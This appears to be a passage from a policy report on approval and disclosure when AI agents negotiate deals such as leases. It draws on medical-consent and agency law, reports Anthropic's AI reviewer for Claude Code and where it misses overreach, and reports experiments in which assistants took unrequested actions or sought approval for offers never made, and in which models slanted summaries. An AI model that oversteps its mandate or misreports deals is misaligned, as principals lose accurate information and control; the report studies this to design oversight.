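The usual way to reduce approval requests is exception-based approval, in which the agent completes ordinary deals and sends only unusual ones back to a person. An ask-first band in a mandate does this for a single term, such as rent. A wider rule could send back any deal with a new supplier, an automatic renewal or a price well above last month's. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets Claude Code work without asking unless the work affects other teams.

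An experiment on people without software backgrounds suggests that exception rules are harder to use well than they sound. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and small purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants approved or refused every action. For others, an AI reviewer handled the actions that looked safe and referred the rest to them. The remaining participants set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

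The people who wrote rules saw fewer requests than those who reviewed every action, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions until a request came, and then they often said yes. A human approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Of the rule-writers who saw the request for the lounge pass, 61% approved it, compared with 32% of the people who reviewed everything.

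This suggests that fewer requests don't automatically mean better decisions. Writing a rule may have made people feel protected, though the experiment can't confirm that. Part of the gap in approval rates comes from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see those requests. No real money changed hands, and 18 actions may be too few to produce much fatigue. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Still, participants in all groups felt equally in control, which is a reason not to judge an approval system by how its users feel about it.

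A property company could avoid the main weakness by limiting "ask" to deals it would consider refusing. For instance, it could allow plumbing repairs up to $300 from known suppliers, forbid contracts that renew automatically, and ask about anything from a new supplier.

### Batches, samples and varied prompts

Batching several deals into one request reduces interruptions and lets the principal compare them, which is useful if Offers A and B are both still open. But an offer may expire before the batch is ready. Batching also makes it tempting to approve everything at once. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, 89.3% of answers came from the "accept all" and "reject all" buttons. A batch of repair jobs should probably have no "approve all" button, even if that annoys the employee.

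Reviewing a random sample of the ordinary deals is more useful for testing the exception rules than for saving money directly. If the property company checks 10 of its 180 lower-risk deals each month, it has about a 6% chance of including the single bad one. A small sample also takes a long time to show whether the rules work. Even if they were no better than chance, the 180 deals would contain 3.6 bad ones on average, and the sample would include one only about every five months. Sampling also makes price thresholds harder to exploit, because a contractor who charges just under the limit can't predict a random check.

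Varying the appearance of prompts is easy, and the field experiment by Vance and colleagues suggests it slows habituation. But it doesn't reduce overload or misplaced trust, and it doesn't help people understand terms such as an exit fee. It would help more to vary the content, by opening each request with whatever makes that deal unusual.

### A second AI reviewer

Another AI can check every deal without getting tired. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code first decides quickly, leaning toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the human to step in.

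Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests in which the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. If a reviewer of repair contracts did equally well, it would flag about four of the company's 200 deals each month, three of them bad, and an employee would have plenty of time to study each one. That assumption is generous, because the 17% comes from a small sample and a dangerous command is often easier to recognize than a poor contract.

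In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't authorized overwriting the project's history. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a lease if it noticed a three-month exit fee, found a message in which the tenant said "just get me something by June", and treated that message as permission to accept the fee.

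Two copies of one model may misread a mandate in the same way, so a second AI reviewer helps most when it uses a different model or at least has different instructions. Its approval doesn't replace the principal's, so any authorization for a deal it lets through must still come from the mandate. It is safest to let the reviewer block deals or send them to a human, but not approve deals the mandate reserves for the principal. Anthropic advises against using its own reviewer in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

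### Whoever sets the filter

A skeptic could say that selecting deals for review only moves the decision to whoever selects them. If an employee sees 20 deals out of 200, the person who chose those 20 has in effect decided the other 180, and the employee's approvals make the system look more supervised than it is.

The skeptic is right that choosing the filter is itself a decision, and often a bigger one than any single approval. Companies already make many such choices for their users. In August 2026 Anthropic made its AI reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The reviewer comes with more than twenty rules about what to block. Users can edit these rules, but Anthropic fixes the instructions for interpreting what a user has authorized. The default rules may well be better than what most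 users would write, but going by the cookie experiments, most users will never change them.

A principal can authorize unseen deals through a filter, just as through a mandate, if they understand what the filter lets through. A company director who lets managers sign contracts up to $10,000 has made a real decision about all those contracts. A principal who doesn't know the rule, or thinks it catches more than it does, hasn't authorized the deals it lets through. For example, a tenant who believes the app will "flag anything unusual" hasn't authorized a three-month exit fee that its designers considered normal.

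Given what happened in Yan's experiment, it is better for the supplier to propose a filter than for people to write every rule themselves. The supplier should state the worst deal the filter would let through without the principal's approval, and the principal can then tighten the filter. The supplier should also keep a list of the deals that went through without approval, so that the principal can look at a few and change the filter if they wouldn't have agreed to them.

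It also matters whether whoever sets the filter profits from the deals that skip review. A rental app that earns a commission from certain landlords could flag every high rent for the tenant's approval but never a high exit fee. The tenant would refuse some of the expensive leases and feel well protected, even though the app had decided every exit fee for them.

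## What the person must be told before approving

When the agent sends Offer A to the tenant for approval, it has to describe the lease. "Twelve months at $1,900. OK?" is accurate but omits the three-month fee for leaving early. The full lease would include the fee, but the tenant might miss it if it's on page nine. Doctors have a similar problem, because they know far more about an operation than the patient and must choose what to pass on. Since 1960, courts in several countries have shifted from asking what doctors usually say to asking what the patient would want to know.

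### From medical custom to the individual patient

In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a woman sued over injuries from cobalt radiation, which her doctor had given her after breast cancer surgery without mentioning any dangers. The Supreme Court of Kansas held that the doctor should have warned her, but it required only the disclosures that a reasonable medical practitioner would make in similar circumstances. Doctors' usual practice therefore largely determined what patients had to be told.

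In English law, the House of Lords took a similar approach in *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985). An operation to relieve Sidaway's pain left her severely disabled. It had carried a 1% to 2% risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots. She lost her case because there was no reliable evidence of what her surgeon, who had since died, had told her. Most of the judges would have measured the surgeon's duty mainly by accepted medical practice, though some added that doctors should answer patients' questions truthfully.

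An American federal appeals court had already rejected medical custom as the test in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), where a surgeon hadn't told a nineteen-year-old that back surgery carried a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment, but can skip dangers most people know about, such as infection. The court decided against requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, because they would have to guess what each patient cared about.

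In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia put some of that burden on doctors. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood, and Christopher Rogers, a surgeon, offered to operate on it. The operation had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing inflammation in her good eye. It did, and she lost her sight. She had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether something could cover the good eye during surgery, but she never asked whether operating on one eye could harm the other. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to find it significant, and it upheld Whitaker's award of more than A$800,000.

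The same test became British law in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, believing that most women in her position would ask for a caesarean if told, and that this was against their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was badly injured.

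The court also criticized the idea that patients can protect themselves by asking questions, because those who know least are least able to ask. Similarly, a tenant who has never heard of an exit fee wouldn't know to ask about one.

### Offer A under each standard

Under the Australian and British test, which this report follows, a material term is any term or fact likely to affect whether this principal would accept a negotiated deal. Suppose the lease would start on July 1, and the tenant has told the agent that their job might end in the spring. The choice of standard changes what the agent must tell the tenant about Offer A.

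| Standard | The agent must mention | What the tenant might read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional custom | What competent leasing agents usually mention | "$1,900 a month for 12 months, with a fee if you leave early." |
| Reasonable tenant | What a reasonable tenant would find significant | "If you leave early, you'll owe $5,700. The landlord would drop this fee for $2,040 a month." |
| This tenant | That, and anything the agent should know this tenant would find significant | "You said your job might end in the spring. If you left at the end of March, this lease would cost you $4,440 more than the one without a fee." |

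The last figure compares nine months' rent plus the fee under Offer A ($22,800) with nine months' rent under Offer B ($18,360).

Professional custom is a poor standard for what an AI agent must disclose. AI leasing agents have no established profession, so the custom would be whatever their suppliers chose to put on the screen. Requiring the agent to disclose what a reasonable tenant would want to know is much better, but that standard doesn't cover the fact most likely to change this tenant's mind.

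The objection that doctors can't know what each patient cares about is also weaker here, because the agent has interviewed the tenant and may have access to their email. If it used the message about the job to choose apartments, it has little excuse for ignoring that message when describing the exit fee. If the supplier avoided asking about the tenant's plans to have less to disclose, the words "should know" would still apply, because any sensible leasing agent would ask.

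In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court warned that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material. Materiality also depends on what the harm would do to the person's life, how much they want the benefit and what else they could choose. A tenant with a 10% chance of leaving early and owing a $5,700 fee would lose $570 on average, much less than the $1,680 a year it would cost to avoid the fee. But if that tenant has $2,000 in savings, they may well prefer to pay $140 a month rather than risk the fee.

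### Which alternatives to mention

An agent that has searched a hundred listings can't describe them all. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) dealt with a similar problem, which treatments a doctor may leave unmentioned. Neil McCulloch had gone to the hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't suggest a drug such as ibuprofen, because McCulloch was no longer in pain and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home, and his family argued that the cardiologist should at least have mentioned such a drug. Some experts would have prescribed one, while others supported the cardiologist.

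The UK Supreme Court ruled for the hospital. If there are ten possible treatments and the doctor considers only four reasonable, the doctor need not mention the other six, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. The doctor must describe all four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and must include the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. The family had argued that whether a treatment is reasonable depends on the patient's own circumstances, objectives and values. The judges thought this test would leave doctors uncertain about the law and give patients too much information.

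For leases, only part of this filtering depends on expertise. The agent can leave out an offer of $2,000 with the same length and fee as Offer A, because it is worse for any tenant. It can also leave out an offer of $2,100, which the mandate forbids. But Offer B has a lower fee and a higher rent than Offer A, so choosing between them depends on what the tenant values.

With the mistaken weights from the short interview, an agent might drop Offer B as clearly inferior, and it could easily present this as professional judgment. The tenant would then never see the offer that could have exposed the mistake. The agent should therefore show at least one rejected offer that does better than the recommended one on something the tenant might care about.

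### Whether the omission changed the decision

Under *Canterbury v Spence*, a patient who sues over an undisclosed risk must prove that the risk happened and caused harm, and that disclosure would probably have led to a refusal. The court considered what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because an injured patient's own answer "hardly represents more than a guess". In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court instead considered what the patient herself would probably have chosen. It relied on the obstetrician's own evidence that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean.

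Suppose the tenant approves Offer A without learning about the fee, then stays the whole year. They have lost nothing, so under the medical rules they would have no claim. But they never decided to take the risk of paying $5,700. Causation matters for deciding compensation, but whether the tenant authorized the agreement depends on what they understood when they approved it.

The High Court of Australia drew a related distinction between consenting to a procedure and being told its risks. A patient's consent may be legally valid if they know in broad terms what the procedure is. A doctor who fails to mention a risk can be negligent, but that failure doesn't make the operation an assault. If courts treated leases the same way, a tenant who knew they were renting that apartment for a year would be bound by the lease, and any complaint about the missing fee would be against the agent's supplier.

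A supplier could fairly easily test whether an omission matters. If refusals rose from 5% to 30% after the supplier added a previously omitted fee to its approval screen, and nothing else changed, then about a quarter of tenants would have refused the lease had they known about it.

### Choosing not to know

Some people would rather not hear the details. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *Montgomery* that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that they don't want to. A tenant can likewise tell the agent, "I trust you, just tell me the rent," and that decision not to know more deserves respect.

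The tenant should have some idea of what they are declining, though. An agent could say, "I've left out one cost that could be more than two months' rent. Do you want to see it?" A tenant who says no has knowingly accepted the uncertainty, unlike one who taps "skip" on a screen that never mentions a cost.

Doctors may also withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health. No similar exception applies to most leases. Even in medicine, under *Canterbury v Spence*, a doctor may not stay silent just because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks they need. An agent that hid the exit fee because Offer A was "a great deal" would be doing what Montgomery's obstetrician did.

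### An approval sheet for Offer A

Here is what the agent could send to the tenant:

| | |
| --- | --- |
| Why I'm asking | The fee for leaving early is more than one month's rent, and you told me to ask about that. |
| The lease | $1,900 a month for 12 months from July 1, or $22,800 in total. |
| Leaving early | You would owe $5,700 on top of the rent up to the day you left. You said your job might end in the spring. |
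| The offer I rejected | The same apartment for $2,040 a month, with no fee. It costs $1,680 more if you stay all year and $4,440 less if you leave at the end of March. |
| No deal | You can refuse both. You would still need a home from July 1, and I have no other offers yet. |
| What I told the landlord | Your income and move-in date. I didn't reveal the most you would pay or that your job might end. |
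| Who pays for me | The company that runs me gets $500 from this landlord if you accept either offer, and nothing if you refuse both. |
| What I don't know | How likely you are to move, whether local law limits the fee, and whether the landlord would accept a smaller one. I haven't asked. |

The tenant can then choose "Accept this lease", "Take the other offer", "Refuse both" or "Ask the landlord for a smaller fee". The buttons should be the same size and color, because the layout of cookie notices strongly affects how people answer them.

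The sheet takes about a minute to read and omits most of the lease, including the rules on noise and keys. But a tenant with a drum kit would need to see the noise rule because it is material to them.

Suppliers would probably most like to remove the agent's admission of ignorance, because it makes the agent look less impressive. But when the agent says "I haven't asked," the tenant learns that they might be able to get the fee down to one month and keep the lower rent, a combination neither offer contains.

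### Where a lease differs from an operation

*Natanson v. Kline* notes that courts often describe the doctor-patient relationship as fiduciary and say that it requires full and frank disclosure. A company that sells negotiating software may have no such duty, and its terms of service may disclaim one. The medical cases therefore don't establish that the company is liable for a poor approval sheet.

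They are still a good guide to what the tenant needs. The High Court of Australia reasoned that doctors alone can't determine how much to disclose, because the patient's decision depends on information that the doctor has and the patient lacks. The tenant's decision likewise depends on information that the agent has and the tenant lacks, whatever the supplier's legal duties.

Approving a negotiated agreement also differs from consenting to medical treatment because there is an opposing party. The tenant's approval sheet contains their plans and possibly their other options, which would be very useful to the landlord. If both sides use the same rental platform, the platform has to hide the sheet from the landlord. If the tenant replies, "Fine, I'd have paid $2,050 anyway", the part of the software that talks to the landlord shouldn't receive that message.

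Even the delay while the agent waits for approval can reveal the limit of what it may sign alone. If it accepts $1,940 instantly but takes three hours to accept $1,960, the landlord can guess that the limit is between the two. The agent could avoid this by waiting a similar time before every acceptance, but it might then lose an apartment to a faster tenant.

### When the agent writes its own summary

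A more serious difference is that the agent is describing a deal it has just negotiated and may have a reason to recommend. Liu's tests showed that some agents already ask for approval of offers the other side never made. A summary can also mislead without saying anything so plainly false.

The best evidence on AI summaries concerns summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most models described the findings as broader than they were. Three models, including ChatGPT-4o, did this in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. If people overgeneralized in 10% of summaries, for example, the models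 would do so in about 35%. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

All these models are old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current agents. Scientific papers also differ from contracts. But an agent could easily make the same kind of error with a lease. Suppose a clause lets the tenant avoid the exit fee if they find a replacement whom the landlord approves in writing. An agent that summarizes this as "You can leave early if you find a replacement" omits the requirement for the landlord's written approval.

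Vague summaries are also a risk. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which models summarizing medical evidence sometimes overstated results and sometimes misrepresented them through ambiguous wording. In a lease summary, "Standard early-exit terms apply" would be similarly ambiguous. If the agent's supplier earns money only when the tenant signs, the agent may produce such summaries even if nobody programmed it to mislead.

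The agent should write only part of the sheet. Ordinary software can copy the rent, length and fee from the landlord's offer, calculate the totals, and list what the agent disclosed from the message log. A different model that took no part in the negotiation could compare the remaining sentences with the lease. Each summary should link to the original clause, so that a suspicious tenant or a friend can check the summary against it. These steps would catch many wrong figures and missing conditions, but would be less reliable at catching a slanted choice of what to include, so the supplier should set the headings in advance.

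### What people understand after they consent

An accurate sheet is useless if the tenant doesn't understand it, and the evidence from medical consent is discouraging. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in clinical trials or had consented for a child.

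| What participants needed to understand | Share who understood | Nearest equivalent for the tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They could withdraw at any time | 76% | They can refuse the lease |
| The potential benefits | 74% | The rent is lower |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67% | Leaving early costs $5,700 |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64% | Offer B |
| Chance determined which treatment they got | 52% | How the agent chose between the offers |

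Only 55% could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over thirty years, even though researchers wrote a great deal about informed consent in that time.

The averages hide large differences between studies. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that between 10% and 96% of participants understood randomization, depending on the study. Some of these studies partly tested memory, and one questioned people up to five years after they consented. A lease is also easier to understand than a placebo-controlled trial. But in one study where participants could look up the answers in the consent form, the share who understood the benefits still ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found the right passage. This is a good reason to put the exit fee near the top of the sheet.

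People also overestimate their own understanding. In another of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 51% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on a test. A checkbox marked "I have read and understood these terms" mostly records how confident the tenant feels.

### Simpler forms

Consent forms can be too short. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues asked 334 Americans to imagine that they were considering joining a stroke-prevention trial. Each person read one of three randomly assigned forms, then answered 14 questions without looking back at it.

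| Form | Words | Reading level | Average score | Felt well informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 21 pages | 7,080 | Just below 11th grade | 66% | 93% |
| Medium, 14 pages | 3,941 | Below 6th grade | 79% | 96% |
| Short, 3 pages | 1,376 | Below 6th grade | 69% | 96% |

The short form did no better than the original, within the margin of error, although its language was as simple as the medium form's. Its readers were also more likely to want more information about the study's procedures. Plain language seems to have helped only when the form contained enough information. Nobody was joining a real trial, and timers on each page encouraged people to read, so the scores may be higher than they would be in practice.

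Almost everyone felt well informed, including the people who got a third of the answers wrong. If a supplier had judged its approval sheets by asking tenants whether they felt informed, it would have rated all three forms about equally.

Emanuel and colleagues also note that people routinely ignore a full consent form when it comes with a short summary. A supplier should therefore assume the approval sheet is the only thing the tenant will read. If the exit fee appears only in the full lease, the supplier can't count the tenant as informed.

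Patients can understand more from a consent form written for their operation than from a general one. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* reviews studies of such forms. In one hospital's project, knee surgery patients understood about 81% of the relevant information when they got a specific form as well as the standard one, compared with about 57% with the standard form alone. In a randomized trial on prostate surgery, a specific form helped patients estimate the chance of needing another operation but didn't improve their estimates of complications. The approval sheet should therefore state the actual fee and date, which would be much more useful than a general warning that "leases may contain exit charges."

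### Asking the tenant to explain it back

Doctors can check understanding with teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they have heard. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than other ways of informing patients. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, also reported a benefit, but they tested teach-back in a role-play about gallbladder surgery, which is weaker evidence about real patients.

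Clinicians use teach-back less than one might expect. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding. Most did so by asking whether the participant had any questions, and only 35% used teach-back. In nearly 83% of the 82 recorded consent discussions in an earlier study, nobody confirmed the participant's understanding. Asking for questions works badly, as relying on patients' questions did in *Sidaway*, because people don't know to ask about what they have missed, such as an exit fee.

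Before the tenant accepts Offer A, the app could ask, "What would happen if you had to move at the end of March?" If the tenant answers "I'd lose my deposit", the app should explain the $5,700 fee again and let them reconsider. This question is better than asking for the amount of the fee, which they could copy from the line above without thinking.

A question like this is worth asking for a lease but not for a $40 repair, since people would soon tap through repeated questions without thinking. Tenants also shouldn't have to answer it correctly to rent a home. If they still don't understand after a second explanation, the app could offer a call with a person.

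### Whether disclosure works at all

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that rules requiring disclosure usually fail, whether in medicine, lending or online contracts. Lawmakers like these rules because they look cheap and few people oppose them. But there are so many disclosures that nobody has time to read them all. Many people lack the literacy or background knowledge to use the information, and many don't want to make the decision. A company can still use the disclosure form to show that its customer agreed.

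Much of the evidence from medicine supports them. Thirty years of effort did not raise understanding in clinical trials, and readers of the best form in the stroke study still got about a fifth of the answers wrong, though that form did much better than the original. Extra information can also affect what people decide. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarizes a 1998 review in which giving people more information and time tended to lower the share who agreed to take part. More information generally made them more aware that they could withdraw and that other treatments existed, but there seemed to be a best amount of detail about side effects, beyond which more detail became a burden.

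The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill had already given a different reply in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They thought the demand for ever fuller information rested on a mistake about what consent is for. People have claims against each other, such as the claim not to be cut with a knife, and a patient who consents to surgery waives that claim for a particular purpose. Consent therefore requires communication good enough for the patient to know what they are waiving. It has to be intelligible, accurate and relevant, but not complete.

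This makes the approval sheet much more manageable. The tenant needs to understand that accepting Offer A commits them to $22,800 and that leaving early would mean paying another $5,700. They can leave most of the boilerplate unread. The agent still needs the test from *Montgomery* to decide what is relevant. Manson and O'Neill also relied on people's obligations not to deceive or manipulate each other. If a supplier has few enforceable duties to the tenant, a short sheet is riskier, because the tenant can't assume that the supplier has left out only harmless details.

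Ben-Shahar and Schneider thought people often want advice more than data. An AI agent could give it to them. "Don't sign this if you might move in the spring" may help the tenant more than the whole sheet would. But the quality of advice depends on the adviser, so the tenant would need to know about the $500 commission even more than about the lease.

If lawmakers mainly want to protect tenants from ruinous exit fees, they should limit the fees, which would help even tenants who never read an approval sheet. But with the fee limited to one month's rent, the tenant would still have to choose between paying $1,900 a month with a possible $1,900 exit fee and paying a higher rent with no exit fee. They need to understand both offers to make that choice.

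## Ratifying, correcting or cancelling a deal afterwards

An approval sheet can't help a tenant whose agent has already signed. Suppose the tenant ruled out any lease longer than a year, but the agent accepted eighteen months at $1,900 and the app sent the notification "Good news, you have a lease!" If the lease doesn't already bind the tenant, perhaps because the landlord knew about the limit, the tenant can refuse it or ratify it, and might ratify it without quite meaning to.

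### Ratification step by step

Under section 4.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a ratified deal takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, describes the rules in *Ratification* as a compromise between the principal's consent and fairness to the counterparty.

| Section | What it requires | The eighteen-month lease |
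| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.03 | Whoever made the deal acted, or claimed to act, as the principal's agent | The software negotiated in the tenant's name |
| 4.04 | The principal has legal capacity when ratifying | The tenant is an adult of sound mind |
| 4.01 | The principal assents, or behaves in a way that reasonably implies assent | The tenant writes "see you on July 1", or moves in |
| 4.06 | The principal knows the material facts | The tenant knows the lease runs for eighteen months |
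| 4.07 | The principal adopts the whole transaction | The tenant can't keep the rent and reject the length |
| 4.05 | The principal acts in time | The landlord hasn't withdrawn, and holding them to the lease would still be fair |
| 4.02 | If all this holds, the deal takes effect from when the agent made it | The lease binds both sides from the day the agent signed |

Section 4.03 is hard to apply to AI because software isn't legally an agent. A federal appeals court relied on that section in a case about an unauthorized text-message advertisement, holding that a company can't ratify what a non-agent did. Applied strictly, this rule would leave the tenant with nothing to ratify. Stern and Greenwood suggest that a court might instead consider whether the customer ratified the conduct of the company running the software. A court could also treat the tenant's later behavior as accepting a new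 offer from the landlord. Either way, the rules on knowledge are a good guide to when someone has adopted a deal they didn't make.

### Moving in without reading the lease

A person who signs a form without reading it is usually bound by it, but ratification requires more knowledge. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction, quotes a case holding that the principal must know all the material facts, whether the ratification is express or implied. The Ninth Circuit's instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. A Guam statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20211*, lets a principal rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. These rules come closer to Faden and Beauchamp's autonomous authorization than almost any others in commercial law.

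Keeping the goods is therefore only evidence of assent. Page writes in *The Law Of Contracts* that a principal who delivers goods under a contract their agent made doesn't ratify the contract unless they knew of it. Similarly, a tenant who moves in believing the lease is for one year hasn't ratified an eighteen-month lease. Once they find out, staying on without complaint starts to look like consent. They can't be expected to move out that day, but they should object in writing at once.

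The knowledge must also concern the right deal. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client later accepted $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that keeping this money ratified the settlement, but the court would not conclude this without more facts, because nothing the client signed had mentioned ratification.

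The case of the tenant who never opened the notification is harder. Section 4.06 protects people who don't realize that they lack information. A tenant who sees "terms attached" and deliberately leaves the attachment closed does realize this, and the Restatement's comments allow a court to find that someone who ignored obvious reasons to investigate took the risk of not knowing. The wording of the notification should therefore matter a good deal, because a tenant who sees "Your agent signed for 18 months, longer than you allowed" learns what they need to know, while one who sees only "Good news" has no reason to look further.

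A principal's silence usually isn't ratification, even if the principal knows all the facts of the deal. But DeMott notes an exception for people whose past dealings give the counterparty reason to read silence as assent. If a property company's agent approves $400 repairs despite a $300 limit, and the company ignores thirty notifications about them, the contractor can reasonably assume that the company agrees. The company may also have given its agent actual authority for the next $400 repair, because the agent could reasonably conclude that the limit no longer applies.

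### All of the deal, and in time

Without section 4.07, the tenant could ratify the $1,900 rent and reject the eighteen-month term, leaving the landlord with a lease they never offered. Ratifying also makes the principal responsible for how the agent got the deal. If the agent invented a competing offer, a tenant who ratifies the lease takes on the legal consequences of that lie.

The time limit protects the landlord from a different kind of opportunism. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option. A tenant with unlimited time could keep looking for a cheaper apartment and hold the landlord to the lease only if they found none. Meanwhile, the landlord would turn away other applicants, thinking the apartment was taken.

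In the United States, the landlord can withdraw before the tenant ratifies, but under English law a later ratification overrides the withdrawal. German law lets the landlord demand an answer and treats two weeks' silence as refusal. The international UNIDROIT Principles, quoted in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, let the landlord set a reasonable deadline, after which the tenant can no longer ratify. An early version of a similar European text treated silence as ratification, but the drafters later reversed that. The German default seems right for AI agents because it gives the landlord certainty without binding a tenant who hasn't read the message.

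A tenant who ratifies can also lose a claim, because ratification normally releases the agent from liability to the principal. Under section 4.02, it doesn't if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. If courts apply these rules to the company behind an AI agent, a tenant who keeps the lease because they would otherwise be homeless should put that reason in writing.

### When the agent obeyed but chose badly

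Suppose the tenant gave the agent the rent-only mandate and it signed Offer A, with the three-month exit fee. The agent stayed within its authority, so the tenant has nothing to ratify or refuse. Most of the other ways to get out of the deal don't help much either.

| Way out | What the tenant must show | Does it help with an obedient but bad choice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic error | They made a slip while dealing with the landlord's software | No |
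| Unilateral mistake | A serious mistake of fact, usually one the landlord knew of or caused | Rarely |
| Unfair terms | The term itself is unfair | Only if the bad choice was also an unfair term |
| Right to withdraw | The law covers this kind of contract, and the deadline hasn't passed | Yes |

Section 10 of UETA, the American model statute on electronic transactions, lets an individual escape the effect of an error they made in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it (Arizona Legislature, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*). The individual must promptly report the error, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This would cover a tenant who types "24" instead of "12" into a landlord's chatbot that has no confirmation screen, but it doesn't cover a tenant who types the same thing into their own agent,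 which then asks the landlord for a two-year lease.

Under the American law of unilateral mistake, a tenant can generally cancel a contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract and made a material difference to the bargain. The landlord must also have known about or caused the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. The tenant must not have taken the risk of being wrong. A misplaced decimal point can qualify. If an agent reads the exit fee correctly but underestimates how much the tenant minds it, the agent has made a poor decision, which isn't usually grounds for cancelling a contract. The landlord could also argue that anyone who delegates a choice knows they will be ignorant of some details.

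Unfair-terms law might remove an oppressive fee, but using an agent could weaken that protection. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts covers only terms that the parties haven't individually negotiated. If the tenant's agent bargained over the exit fee, a business landlord could argue that the directive doesn't cover it. If that argument succeeded, the tenant would have less protection against a fee they had never heard of than against one in the landlord's standard form. A court could avoid this by considering whether the tenant, and not just their agent, had a real chance to influence the fee.

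A right to withdraw works best because the buyer needn't give a reason. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers generally have 14 days to cancel a purchase made at a distance, and since June 19, 2026, businesses selling through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function. However, the directive excludes residential leases, so the tenant could return a sofa their agent chose but couldn't cancel the lease this way. It also has exceptions for made-to-order goods and hotel bookings for specific dates, among others. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

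### Who pays when the customer disputes a payment

Suppose the agent has a $1,000 budget and buys a $900 sofa in a color the tenant hates. The tenant still permitted the payment. A bank needs to know whether it had permission to move the money, and it usually can't see whether the purchase was any good, so a payment can be "authorized" in banking law even when the purchase was unwanted.

The result may be the same in the United States even if the sofa costs $1,200. Goodwin says that under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, a payment counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent did something the consumer didn't intend. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a charge is authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept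 or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant then usually bears the loss. Goodwin warns that this gives people who simply dislike what their agent bought a reason to claim that it didn't arrive as agreed. For wires and commercial payment orders, a bank that follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer to a payment, even an unauthorized one.

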